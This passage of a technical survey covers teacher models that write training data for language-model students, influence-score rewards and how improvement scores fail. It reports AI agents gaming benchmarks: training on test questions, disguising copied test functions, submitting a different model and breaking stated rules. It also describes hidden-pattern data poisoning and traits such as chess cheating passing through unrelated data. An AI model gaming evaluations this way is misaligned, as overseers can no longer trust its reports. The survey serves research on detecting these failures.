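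Other methods avoid unrolling by changing the problem. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how much weight to give each dialogue in a fixed mixture of real and synthetic ones. It trains one copy of a language model on the weighted mixture alone, and another on the mixture plus a validation set of real dialogues. The method gives more weight to dialogues that the second copy fits better than the first, since learning from them seems compatible with doing well on real tasks. It needs only ordinary gradients, but it doesn't train a model to write new dialogues.

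### The influence score

Let J(θ) be the student's score on the target set and Δθ the change in its weights from a training step. If the step is small, then

J(θ + Δθ) ≈ J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), Δθ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products. J(θ) doesn't depend on what the teacher writes, so the estimated gain is the inner product alone.

With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, Δθ is the learning rate η times the average of the gradients g₁, …, gₙ from n exercises. The estimated gain is therefore

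(η/n) × [⟨∇J(θ), g₁⟩ + … + ⟨∇J(θ), gₙ⟩].

Each term belongs to one exercise and can serve as that exercise's reward in a policy gradient, which avoids unrolling.

Suppose the student has two weights and the target gradient is (3, 4). Three exercises would cause these updates:

| Exercise | Update | Inner product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
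| C | (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 |

The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. With a learning rate of 0.01, the student's score would rise by about 0.24 after training on exercise A, stay the same after B and fall by 0.25 after C. Exercise B might be a sound question about an unrelated subject, and C might have a wrong reference answer. If the student solves each exercise half the time, a reward based on difficulty is the same for all three.

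Chen and colleagues use the cosine in INFUSER because longer answers tend to produce larger gradients, which would bias the inner product towards exercises with long answers. But the cosine also removes useful information about the size of an update. An exercise with an update of (0.04, 0.03) would have the same cosine as A, although it would raise the student's score only a hundredth as much.

The score also has to account for the optimiser. INFUSER trains its student with AdamW, a version of Adam that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the typical sizes in the example are 4 and 1, the update for A becomes (1, 3), and its cosine is almost unchanged at 0.95. But the update for B becomes (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.57, so an exercise that looks harmless under SGD can hurt the student under AdamW.

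In full, INFUSER's score for an exercise with gradient g is

s = cosine(∇J(θ), Γ), where Γ = g / (√v + ε).

v is AdamW's running average of squared gradients, updated as if this exercise were the only one in the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chen and colleagues leave out AdamW's momentum, an average of past gradients, because it is the same for every exercise and would make the exercises harder to compare.

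### How INFUSER trains its teacher

INFUSER starts its teacher and student from the same checkpoint and trains them as separate models with reinforcement learning. The teacher writes its questions from 12,260 passages of open-access textbooks on biochemistry, physics, astronomy and geography. The target set, which Chen and colleagues call a development set, contains 800 science questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. ChatGPT searched for the textbooks using only the subject labels of these questions.

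Each of the 100 training rounds has six steps:

1. The student answers each of the 800 development questions eight times, and the system computes the target gradient.
2. The teacher reads 128 passages and writes eight questions with answers for each.
3. The student attempts every question eight times, and the system computes a gradient for each question.
4. The influence score of each question becomes the teacher's reward. Questions in the wrong format get zero.
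5. The teacher's weights change.
6. The student trains on the answers it gave in step 3, with a reward of 1 for matching the teacher's answer and 0 otherwise.

The teacher never sees the development questions, and the student doesn't train on them.

Influence scores are small and noisy, and GRPO can amplify the noise because it divides each score's difference from its group's mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the influence scores of eight questions from one passage have a standard deviation of 0.0001, while those from another passage have a standard deviation of 0.0009. A question one standard deviation above its group's mean gets an advantage of 1 in both groups, even if the differences in the first are only noise. Dividing by the batch's average standard deviation, 0.0005, would instead give advantages of 0.2 and 1.8, so passages with widely varying scores would dominate the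 update.

Chen and colleagues add the two denominators together, in a method they call DuGRPO:

(s − group mean) / (group standard deviation + average standard deviation in the batch).

This formula, which also has a small constant in the denominator, gives about 0.17 and 0.64. The passage with nearly equal scores has less effect than under GRPO, and the other passage has less effect than under division by the batch average.

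A full INFUSER run with an 8-billion-parameter student took about 614 GPU-hours on H100s. Computing the target gradient took 24% of the time. Scoring the questions took 20%, slightly less than the student's own update, and produced up to 1,024 separate rewards in a round. SOAR used about two and a half to three times as many GPU-hours with a 3-billion-parameter model, though the two systems differ too much for a controlled comparison.

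### Results against other systems

Chen and colleagues tested INFUSER with Qwen3-8B-Base on 14 benchmarks in four groups:

| System | General reasoning | Mathematics and physics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 26.1% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| R-Zero | 37.1% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 37.6% | 30.3% | 39.9% | 53.2% |
| SPICE | 38.8% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
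| R-Few | 38.9% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| INFUSER | 40.6% | 31.5% | 40.5% | 53.3% |

The figures for SPICE and for R-Few, which guides self-play with a few human-written examples, come from those systems' own papers. Chen and colleagues advise caution with these figures, and differences in evaluation could account for part of INFUSER's lead of almost two points. Chen and colleagues trained and tested R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* themselves, but neither system uses textbooks or 800 questions with verified answers, so INFUSER's lead over them doesn't isolate the effect of the influence score.

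INFUSER's lead was smaller with a 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 35.4% in general reasoning, compared with 35.0% for SPICE, but in mathematics and physics it scored 25.7%, below *Absolute Zero* at 26.5%.

For each run, Chen and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on 2,000 validation questions, none of which were coding questions. Many of the validation questions come from the benchmarks in the final test, which can make the results slightly too high. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure for the baselines they ran.

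### How much the trained teacher adds

The earlier comparison of trained and frozen teachers is a better test of the teacher's contribution. The table adds a student that Chen and colleagues trained directly on the 800 development questions, and the average of INFUSER's three main runs. Every row except the last comes from a single run.

| Source of the student's questions | General reasoning | Mathematics and physics | Medicine | Coding |
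|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher, 8 billion parameters | 40.4% | 28.6% | 40.1% | 52.6% |
| Frozen teacher, 32 billion parameters | 42.0% | 29.4% | 42.4% | 52.7% |
| The 800 development questions | 40.3% | 32.2% | 41.6% | 51.1% |
| Trained teacher, run used in the original comparison | 41.7% | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.7% |
| Trained teacher, average of three runs | 40.6% | 31.5% | 40.5% | 53.3% |

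In general reasoning, questions from the frozen 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's score by 6.0 points, and those from the trained teacher raised it by 6.2 on average. Almost all of this gain therefore came from practising on textbook questions, and very little from the influence score. The 32-billion-parameter teacher did even better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its broader knowledge.

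The trained teacher made more difference in mathematics and physics, but its three runs varied widely, scoring 33.3%, 32.9% and 28.3%. The lowest score was slightly below that of the run with a frozen teacher. The original comparison used the highest-scoring run both in general reasoning and in mathematics and physics, so it probably overstates the typical advantage.

The results from training directly on the development questions are also striking. This needed no teacher, yet on average INFUSER did only slightly better in general reasoning and slightly worse in mathematics and physics. Chen and colleagues object that such training makes the questions useless for measuring progress, and they checked for memorisation using the other 9,038 science questions in SuperGPQA:

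| Student | The 800 development questions | The other 9,038 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4% | 30.1% |
| Trained on the development questions | 86.5% | 38.4% |
| INFUSER | 41.9% | 39.2% |

The student that trained on the development questions had clearly memorised many of them. INFUSER's student scored only slightly higher on those 800 questions than on the rest, both before and after training, so few of the answers can have leaked through the teacher's reward. On the unseen questions, INFUSER's student led the other by less than a point. INFUSER's main practical advantage is that the development questions remain usable as a test, though they are no longer fully independent of the training.

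The teacher's questions did improve. Chen and colleagues gave questions from different stages of training to the original Qwen model and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At the start, GPT-5.4 agreed with the teacher's reference answers 64.5% of the time, 5.0 percentage points more often than Qwen. By round 90, it agreed 70.3% of the time and the gap had grown to 13.6 points. A question that a strong model answers and a weak one does not is probably difficult because it requires more ability. Still, GPT-5.4 disagreed with almost 30% of the later reference answers, some of which were probably wrong.

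Three simpler versions of INFUSER scored between 28.0% and 28.8% in mathematics and physics, about the same as a frozen teacher, and did slightly worse than it in general reasoning. One replaced DuGRPO with GRPO's normalisation, another divided only by the batch average, and the third used SGD gradients in the influence score. These results suggest that both DuGRPO's normalisation and the adjustment for AdamW are necessary, but each version ran only once, and one run of the complete method also ended at about 28%.

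In that weak run, the student had learned to write short answers of about 800 tokens. Across six runs, the length of the student's answers correlated almost perfectly (0.997) with its accuracy in mathematics and physics. Three of these runs added competition mathematics problems with known answers to both the training data and the development set. With these problems, the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.80 points to 0.48 and the average rose by one point, while the other three subject groups lost about one point each. The variation therefore seems to come largely from whether the student keeps reasoning at length, which the science questions alone did not ensure.

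The teacher's learning rate also mattered. Averaged over all 14 benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 37.1% with a frozen teacher and 36.3%, 38.7% and 37.3% with teachers trained at successively higher learning rates. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate beat the frozen teacher by only 0.4 points. INFUSER also helped a different starting model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which was already trained to follow instructions. The student's average rose from 27.7% to 28.7% with a frozen teacher and to 29.8% with a trained one.

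### Training a writer of rubrics

*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) uses a similar score to train a model that writes rubrics, which are instructions for turning a particular document into a good question and answer. Two models share the teacher's work. An 8-billion-parameter model reads a document and writes a rubric, and a frozen Qwen3-235B-Instruct uses both to write the question and answer. GRPO trains the rubric writer. The student later learns from the finished data by supervised fine-tuning.

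The reward is

V × influence − λ(1 − V),

where V is 1 if the question and answer pass automatic checks and 0 if they fail. The checks cover formatting, safety and whether the question is trivial. A text that fails loses λ points however useful its gradient appears, so the rubric writer can't earn a reward with broken text that happens to push the student in the right direction. The size of λ matters. If λ is 0.1, a valid question with an influence of −0.2 earns less than an invalid one.

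Fan and colleagues found that datasets with higher average influence generally produced more accurate students. Similarity between the texts' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) predicted accuracy poorly, because a synthetic question can resemble a real one and still move the student's weights in a different direction.

OptimSyn fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on its own data and compared it with students trained on existing datasets. In the humanities and social sciences, OptimSyn came first on three of six benchmarks, including history questions from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 57.0%, against 52.8% for the next best dataset. In medicine, it came first on one of six and tied for first on another, MedQA. The MedQA result is not a fair test, because the benchmark's test questions also served as the target set for the influence score. The datasets also differ in size and origin, so this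 comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from the reward.

### Where the estimate fails

An influence score estimates the effect of a very small training step, and the estimate becomes less accurate for larger steps. For the student that is a single number θ, the score is −(θ − 1)². The gradient at θ = 0 is 2, so the estimated gain from increasing θ by Δ is 2Δ. The actual gain is 2Δ − Δ², so the estimate is too high by Δ².

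| Size of the step | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the estimate's error shrinks with the square of the step size, and that INFUSER's student has a learning rate of only two millionths. This supports the estimate for one step, but the student can take several steps on each batch of questions, and all the scores are based on its weights before the first step.

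The estimate also treats examples as independent. Two edits that each move the numerical student by 1 would gain 1 point each on their own, but together they would move it to θ = 2 and gain nothing. Similarly, two exercises that teach the same fact both get full credit, although the second may add little. An exercise that helps only in combination with another may get no credit.

Noise is a further problem, because the system estimates the target gradient from a limited number of questions and answers. Chen and colleagues varied the size of the development set with the 4-billion-parameter model:

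| Development questions | Student's average on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (frozen teacher) | 33.2% |
| 100 | 32.1% |
| 200 | 32.4% |
| 400 | 33.3% |
| 800 | 33.5% |

With 100 or 200 questions, training the teacher gave worse results than not training it. Each result comes from a single run and the differences are small, but they fit the expectation that a poor estimate of the target direction would mislead the teacher.

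Very hard target questions make the gradient even less reliable. A question that the student fails in all eight attempts adds nothing to the target gradient. A question that the student solves once in 400 attempts would have only a 2% chance of contributing in a given round. INFUSER's score would therefore work badly with a target set like SOAR's, although measuring gains on such questions by retraining is noisy too.

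### Exact credit over several steps

Dataset Policy Gradient, the method of Thrush and colleagues, addresses large steps and interactions by following the student's training all the way through. The teacher learns by reinforcement, and the student by supervised fine-tuning. Each of the teacher's texts has a weight wᵢ in the student's loss. All the weights equal 1 and stay there, but the system calculates the derivative

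∂Φ/∂wᵢ,

where Φ is the chosen measure of the trained student. This is the rate at which Φ would change if text i counted slightly more during training, and it becomes the teacher's reward for that text. One training run provides a reward for every text in it.

For the numerical student, suppose two edits both have the value 1 and each moves the student halfway to 1, first from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. An influence score calculated at the start estimates a gain of 1 from each edit. The derivative through both steps is only 0.125 for each, because the edits largely repeat each other and the student is already close to its target. Removing either edit would lower the score by 0.1875. The exact derivative is much closer to this, but it still measures the effect of a small change in an edit's weight rather than the effect of removing the edit.

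Thrush and colleagues calculate the derivatives with a recent method that makes unrolling practical for language models. Unrolling still takes a lot of compute, so they used a small student model, GPT-2, when the inner loop had many steps, and ran only one step when the student was Llama 3.2 Instruct.

They also prove a theorem about these rewards. Ideally, the teacher would follow the gradient of the average score that students reach after training on whole datasets. The theorem states that the separate rewards give nearly the same gradient if the student's batches are large and its learning rate is small relative to the number of steps. The error is at most of order

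η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT),

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and T the number of steps.

The proof assumes that the student trains with SGD on a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss. It also assumes that the gradients and Φ are bounded and that the teacher's probabilities change smoothly with its weights. A language model's loss is not convex, and the most successful experiments used Adam rather than SGD, so the theorem supports the idea behind the method but does not guarantee the experimental results.

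### Why the optimiser matters

The choice between Adam and SGD had a large effect. In one experiment, Thrush and colleagues tried to make the student's weights display the number 67 in a grid of 42 pixels. Each pixel was black or white depending on whether one particular weight went up or down during training. The teacher could influence these weights only through its paraphrases of Wikipedia articles.

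With Adam and 96 training steps in the inner loop, the teacher's texts came close to producing a perfect image on the first attempt and got every pixel right on the second, which used a different sample of articles. No run with one or eight steps produced a perfect image. SGD failed even after a search over many learning rates, and so did a simpler method that gave all the texts in a dataset the same reward.

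For a single SGD step, the derivative reduces to the inner product from the influence score. With Adam, the derivative has other terms because each text also affects the number by which Adam divides the gradient. In Adam's first step, this division makes nearly every weight move by the same amount, up or down. If the other texts' gradients for a weight nearly cancel out, a text with a very small gradient can determine which way that weight moves. An SGD calculation would assign that text very little influence, which may explain why it failed here.

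SGD was more useful in another experiment, where the goal was to predict stories in a language other than English. The teacher received English articles, and its prompt didn't mention translation. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 3.2 Instruct on new stories. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Each student given paraphrases trained on 10 million tokens, while those in the last row trained on a much smaller set of about 2,300 stories.

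| Training material | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 |
| Paraphrases from the untrained teacher | 141.0 | 218.4 |
| Paraphrases from the teacher trained with SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 |
| Paraphrases from the teacher trained with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| Stories from the same benchmark | 43.8 | 17.9 |

With Adam, the teacher for Spanish began to write fiction and then switched to Spanish. With SGD, the teacher's texts helped even though they were not in Spanish. Training directly on stories from the benchmark worked best, so someone who already has suitable examples would have little reason to use this method.

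Thrush and colleagues also rewarded a teacher for writing text that a language classifier labelled as Spanish. The teacher ended up repeating a phrase about "el año" (the year). This text raised the student's perplexity on Spanish stories to 368.0, because the reward depended only on the classifier's output and not on the text's effect on the student.

### Patterns in the student's weights

The QR code experiment was a larger version of the one with the number 67. The code specified the direction in which each of 441 weights, arranged in a 21 × 21 grid, should change. In each of 200 outer steps, the teacher wrote 98,304 paraphrases and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps, for a total of almost 20 million paraphrases. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once, but a phone could scan the result.

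The paraphrases that produced the number 67 still looked fairly ordinary. One of the last was a slightly clumsy profile of the German rally co-driver Timo Gottschalk, and nothing in it suggested a hidden pattern. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same technique to poison training data.

The text stayed readable for some targets, but when the teacher's goal was to shrink a large matrix of the student's weights, its paraphrase of the same article became a string of unrelated words. The reward had no term for readability or accuracy, so the teacher got no penalty for writing nonsense.

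## What an improvement score does not measure

A teacher rewarded for its student's measured improvement should produce a better student. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The target set represents the tasks people care about.
2. A higher score on it means that the student has learned something.
3. Training does no harm outside the target set.
4. People can check the edits and catch what the score misses.

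Sundaram and colleagues argue that rewarding the teacher for the student's measured progress ties the teacher's questions to real learning. They say this discourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The evidence supports their claim only when the teacher has few ways to hack the reward.

### The target set and the real goal

Some of the best evidence comes from AI agents that train other models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave each agent a base model with up to 4 billion parameters, one of seven benchmarks and ten hours on a single GPU. The agent collected or wrote training data, trained the model and submitted the result. It therefore acted as a teacher, with far more freedom than SOAR's teacher, and the base model was its student. The agents were scored on student improvement, but nobody used the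 results to update their weights.

On BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, one agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own instruction-tuned version. Rank and colleagues point out that the agent's model is more specialised, because the agent trained it for one test while Google built a general-purpose assistant. The BFCL score doesn't show which other abilities the agent's model lacks.

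A broader target set helps, but someone still has to choose the mix. Adding competition mathematics to INFUSER's training improved results in mathematics and physics but slightly worsened them in the other subjects. Testing for transfer also helps. SOAR's gains carried over to OlympiadBench, though that benchmark is also competition mathematics.

### Leaks, coaching and learning

Suppose the target set consists of multiplication questions with whole-number answers, including 17 × 24. A training edit can raise the student's score by giving away the answer, 408. It can also coach the student to reply with a bare number, which is what the automatic check expects. Or it can teach multiplication. Different tests tell these cases apart:

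| What the student picks up | Target set | New questions from the same test | Multiplication inside a word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Higher score | No change | No change |
| The expected format | Higher score | Higher score | No change |
| Multiplication | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score |

Holding back half of a benchmark therefore exposes leaked answers but not coaching.

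A large share of a gain can come from teaching the student to follow instructions and format its answers. In PostTrainBench, untrained base models averaged 7.5% when they received only the questions and 18.1% when their prompts also included a few examples. The best agent's students averaged 23.2%. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach around 30% mostly through this kind of teaching, which is useful to someone who wants a working model but adds little knowledge or reasoning ability. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later reported 36.4% for the best agent, well below the 51.1% of the developers' own instruction-tuned models.

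Answers can leak even if the teacher never sees the questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three routes: examples from a common source end up in both the training and test data, training examples closely resemble test examples, or someone queries the same held-out set too many times. Leakage by the last route is possible in SOAR, where a full run takes 800 rewards from the same few hundred problems. But each reward reveals very little, and Sundaram and colleagues ran their final test on other problems. INFUSER's results also showed little sign of leakage.

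The student may also know the answers before training begins. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving these examples no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the models' ranking. If a student has memorised answers, an edit could raise its score just by making them easier to retrieve. This is less likely with SOAR's problems because the student had failed each of them 128 times.

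### How often agents cheated

Rank and colleagues told the agents not to train on test data and not to submit a different model. A language model then audited each run's code and data. It flagged 23 cases of contamination, involving five of the agents in an extended evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 flags in 84 runs, or about one run in seven. Eight of those flags involved HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best agent, had none.

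The agents used four methods:

- They trained directly on the benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a science test ten times, with a comment in its code saying that the aim was to overfit.
- They copied test questions into scripts that supposedly generated new examples. Opus 4.6 once added "_custom" to the names of copied functions and left the rest unchanged.
- They studied the evaluation and wrote data to match. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of a health benchmark and wrote training examples to fit them.
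- They used public datasets that already contained problems derived from the benchmark.

Rank and colleagues also found one swapped model. After its attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base had failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's instruction-tuned version instead.

Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without noticing that they were test questions. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's interface, then did so more than four hours later, when the rule had probably dropped out of its context. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower and was never flagged.

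Leaks can happen without an intention to cheat. *LeakBench* (2026) covers agents that build models to predict patients' risks. One simple procedure adds whichever variable most improves the score, and it selected information recorded after the moment of prediction when the data included it. Several language-model agents often did the same.

These results show what capable agents do when told to raise a score, but they don't show that rewarding a model for student improvement teaches it to cheat, although such a reward would presumably reinforce any cheating that went undetected. A developer who used PostTrainBench's score as a reward would need a harsher penalty than the benchmark's own, which gives a run caught cheating the base model's score. Suppose that score is 20%, honest training would reach 22%, cheating would reach 80%, and the judge catches nine in ten cheating runs. Cheating would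 then score 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26% on average, compared with 22% for honest training. If caught runs scored zero instead, cheating would average 8%.

Gao and colleagues come closer to training an agent on student improvement. They recorded stronger agents training models on 281 tasks, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 35-billion-parameter agent to imitate selected runs. One filter kept runs in which the trained model had improved. Another removed runs with bad practices, such as using very little data or leaving the model unable to end its answers. The full procedure also removed runs with detected cheating. They tested the resulting agents on a shorter version of PostTrainBench, where a score of 0 means no improvement over the base model and 100 means matching the official instruction-tuned model.

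| Runs the agent learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Runs that improved the model | 26.1 |
| Runs without the listed bad practices | 30.7 |
| Runs that passed both filters | 53.3 |

A student's improvement alone was therefore a poor guide to which runs were worth imitating. Some sloppy runs still raise a score, and an agent that copies them may do badly on another task. However, the test covers only 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and Gao and colleagues don't separate the effect of removing cheating from the effect of removing ordinary mistakes.

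SOAR's teacher has no tools and cannot look up the target problems, so it cannot use most of these methods. These limits support Sundaram and colleagues' view of their own system better than they support a general claim that measured improvement prevents reward hacking.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

SEAL's gradual forgetting of earlier passages shows that training can do harm the reward doesn't measure. *Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, is harder to notice because the student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait.

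Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher in its prompt that it loved a certain animal or person, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the teacher's continuations. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the teacher's prompt. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without that prompt.

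With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 0.06% of the time. The student whose teacher had been told to love Trump named him about 78% of the time. But some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from a teacher told to love that animal. The effect was also weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If teacher and student start with the same weights, imitating the teacher on any data will, under suitable conditions, move the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's change.

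To see why, let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, a gradient step with learning rate η changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

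η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. If Δ came from a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also strengthens the trait, or at least doesn't weaken it.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its trait score is 3w₁ + 4w₂, and its output on an unrelated input is w₁ + 2w₂. A gradient step on the trait moves the teacher to (0.3, 0.4), which gives it a trait score of 2.5 and an unrelated output of 1.1. A student at (0, 0) then takes one step, with a learning rate of 0.1, to match only the teacher's unrelated output. The student moves to (0.11, 0.22), and its trait score rises to 1.21.

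Another student starts at (−1, 1.25), with a trait score of 2 and an unrelated output of 1.5. It has to lower its unrelated output to match the teacher, and its trait score falls to 1.56, further from the teacher's 2.5. Without a shared starting point, imitation on unrelated data can move the trait in either direction.

The theorem covers small steps and doesn't predict the size of the effect. The data can also transmit more than simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A rise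 in the target score may therefore have little to do with the apparent content of the edits.

### When the effect appears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adapters. In their experiments the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

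Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this account. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened steadily as the rank increased. With about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. High-rank students also picked up the preference when training penalised large weights or used a larger number of distinct examples. Feng and colleagues conclude that constraining the training strengthens the effect, whether or not the constraint is an adapter. A developer who restricts an update to protect the student could therefore make this problem worse.

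Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so the effect does not require adapters. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same base model. The table shows the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

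| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The newer results suggest that it does occur but is usually far weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because the student learns an internal direction that reproduces the effect of the teacher's prompt, and parts of this direction are specific to one model.

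### What this means for teachers and students with one starting point

The teacher and student come from the same model in SOAR, INFUSER and R-Zero, and in some experiments with RLT and Dataset Policy Gradient. Subliminal learning is strongest in this case, so a teacher that developed an unwanted trait during the outer loop might pass it on through edits that look useful. This is an inference from the experiments on preferences and cheating, and it has not been shown in any of these systems.

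It applies most directly to RLT and Dataset Policy Gradient, whose students imitate the teacher's text. In SOAR, INFUSER and R-Zero, the students learn by reinforcement from their own answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) provides the closest evidence for that kind of training. Its students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The students never saw anything the judge had written, yet their preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental setups. The effects were very small, typically changing the odds of one animal's name over another's by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. SOAR's student receives even less information, because an automatic check only compares its answer with the teacher's.

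The teacher can pass on a bad trait only if it has one, and training it to write useful exercises may never give it one. But if the teacher did pass on a bad trait, the improvement score wouldn't show it, because the score doesn't depend on what the student does outside the target set.

### What people can learn from reading the edits

A separate teacher leaves a record of its edits. People can read the edits, filter them before use and test them on a copy of the student. If the student later behaves badly, they can search the record for the cause and retrain without the suspect edits. This is an advantage over an update that leaves only changed weights.

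How much of the generated text a person can read depends on the system. SOAR's promoted students trained on no more than 256 generated questions, which one person could check in a day or two. INFUSER's teacher writes up to about 100,000 questions in a run, and the QR code experiment used almost 20 million paraphrases.

Readers also need to know what to look for. Filtering out questions with wrong answers would have removed about two thirds of SOAR's promotion questions, some of which may have been useful. Searching for copied test questions catches exact matches, but *BAITBENCH* notes that paraphrasing defeats it.

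Some effects of training data can't be seen by reading it. The paraphrases that put a pattern into a student's weights looked fairly ordinary. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Statistics may reveal more in other cases. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced each number in a teacher's sequences with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, so comparing frequencies might have exposed the data there. In OLMo models, it preserved 5% to 36%.

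### Safeguards

The most direct protection against leaks and coaching is a final test with questions that played no part in the reward. At least some of those questions should require the same skill in a different format.

Validity gates reject bad edits before the student trains on them. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a system that checks every data source for properly structured questions and answers. It rejects health data containing the benchmark's grading criteria or its canary strings (markers that benchmark authors add to identify copies). It also keeps the examples used to diagnose the student's weaknesses out of the training data, and allows training only from the assigned base model.

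*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use tools, provides better evidence that such barriers work. Simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A barrier that works on easy target problems may therefore need retesting on hard ones.

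Tests for lost abilities can go into the reward itself. If G is a set of other tasks, the teacher's reward could be

gain on the target set − λ × loss on G.

With λ = 1, an edit that raises the target-set score by 5 points and lowers the score on G by 4 gets a reward of 1, while one that adds 3 points without lowering the score on G gets a reward of 3. But this makes G part of what the teacher optimises, so developers also need tests that are not used in the reward.

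Unwanted traits are harder to test for, because nobody can list them all. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest some ways to avoid missing them:

- Include everyday requests as well as direct questions. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal in stories.
- Test with the prompts used in training, since Nief and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared with other prompts.
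- Look for related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.
- Vary the details of requests. One of Dubiński and colleagues' students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name.

A control student makes these tests more informative. Developers could train one copy of the student on edits from the trained teacher and another, the control, on edits from the untrained teacher. Any difference between the two students would come from the outer loop's changes to the teacher.

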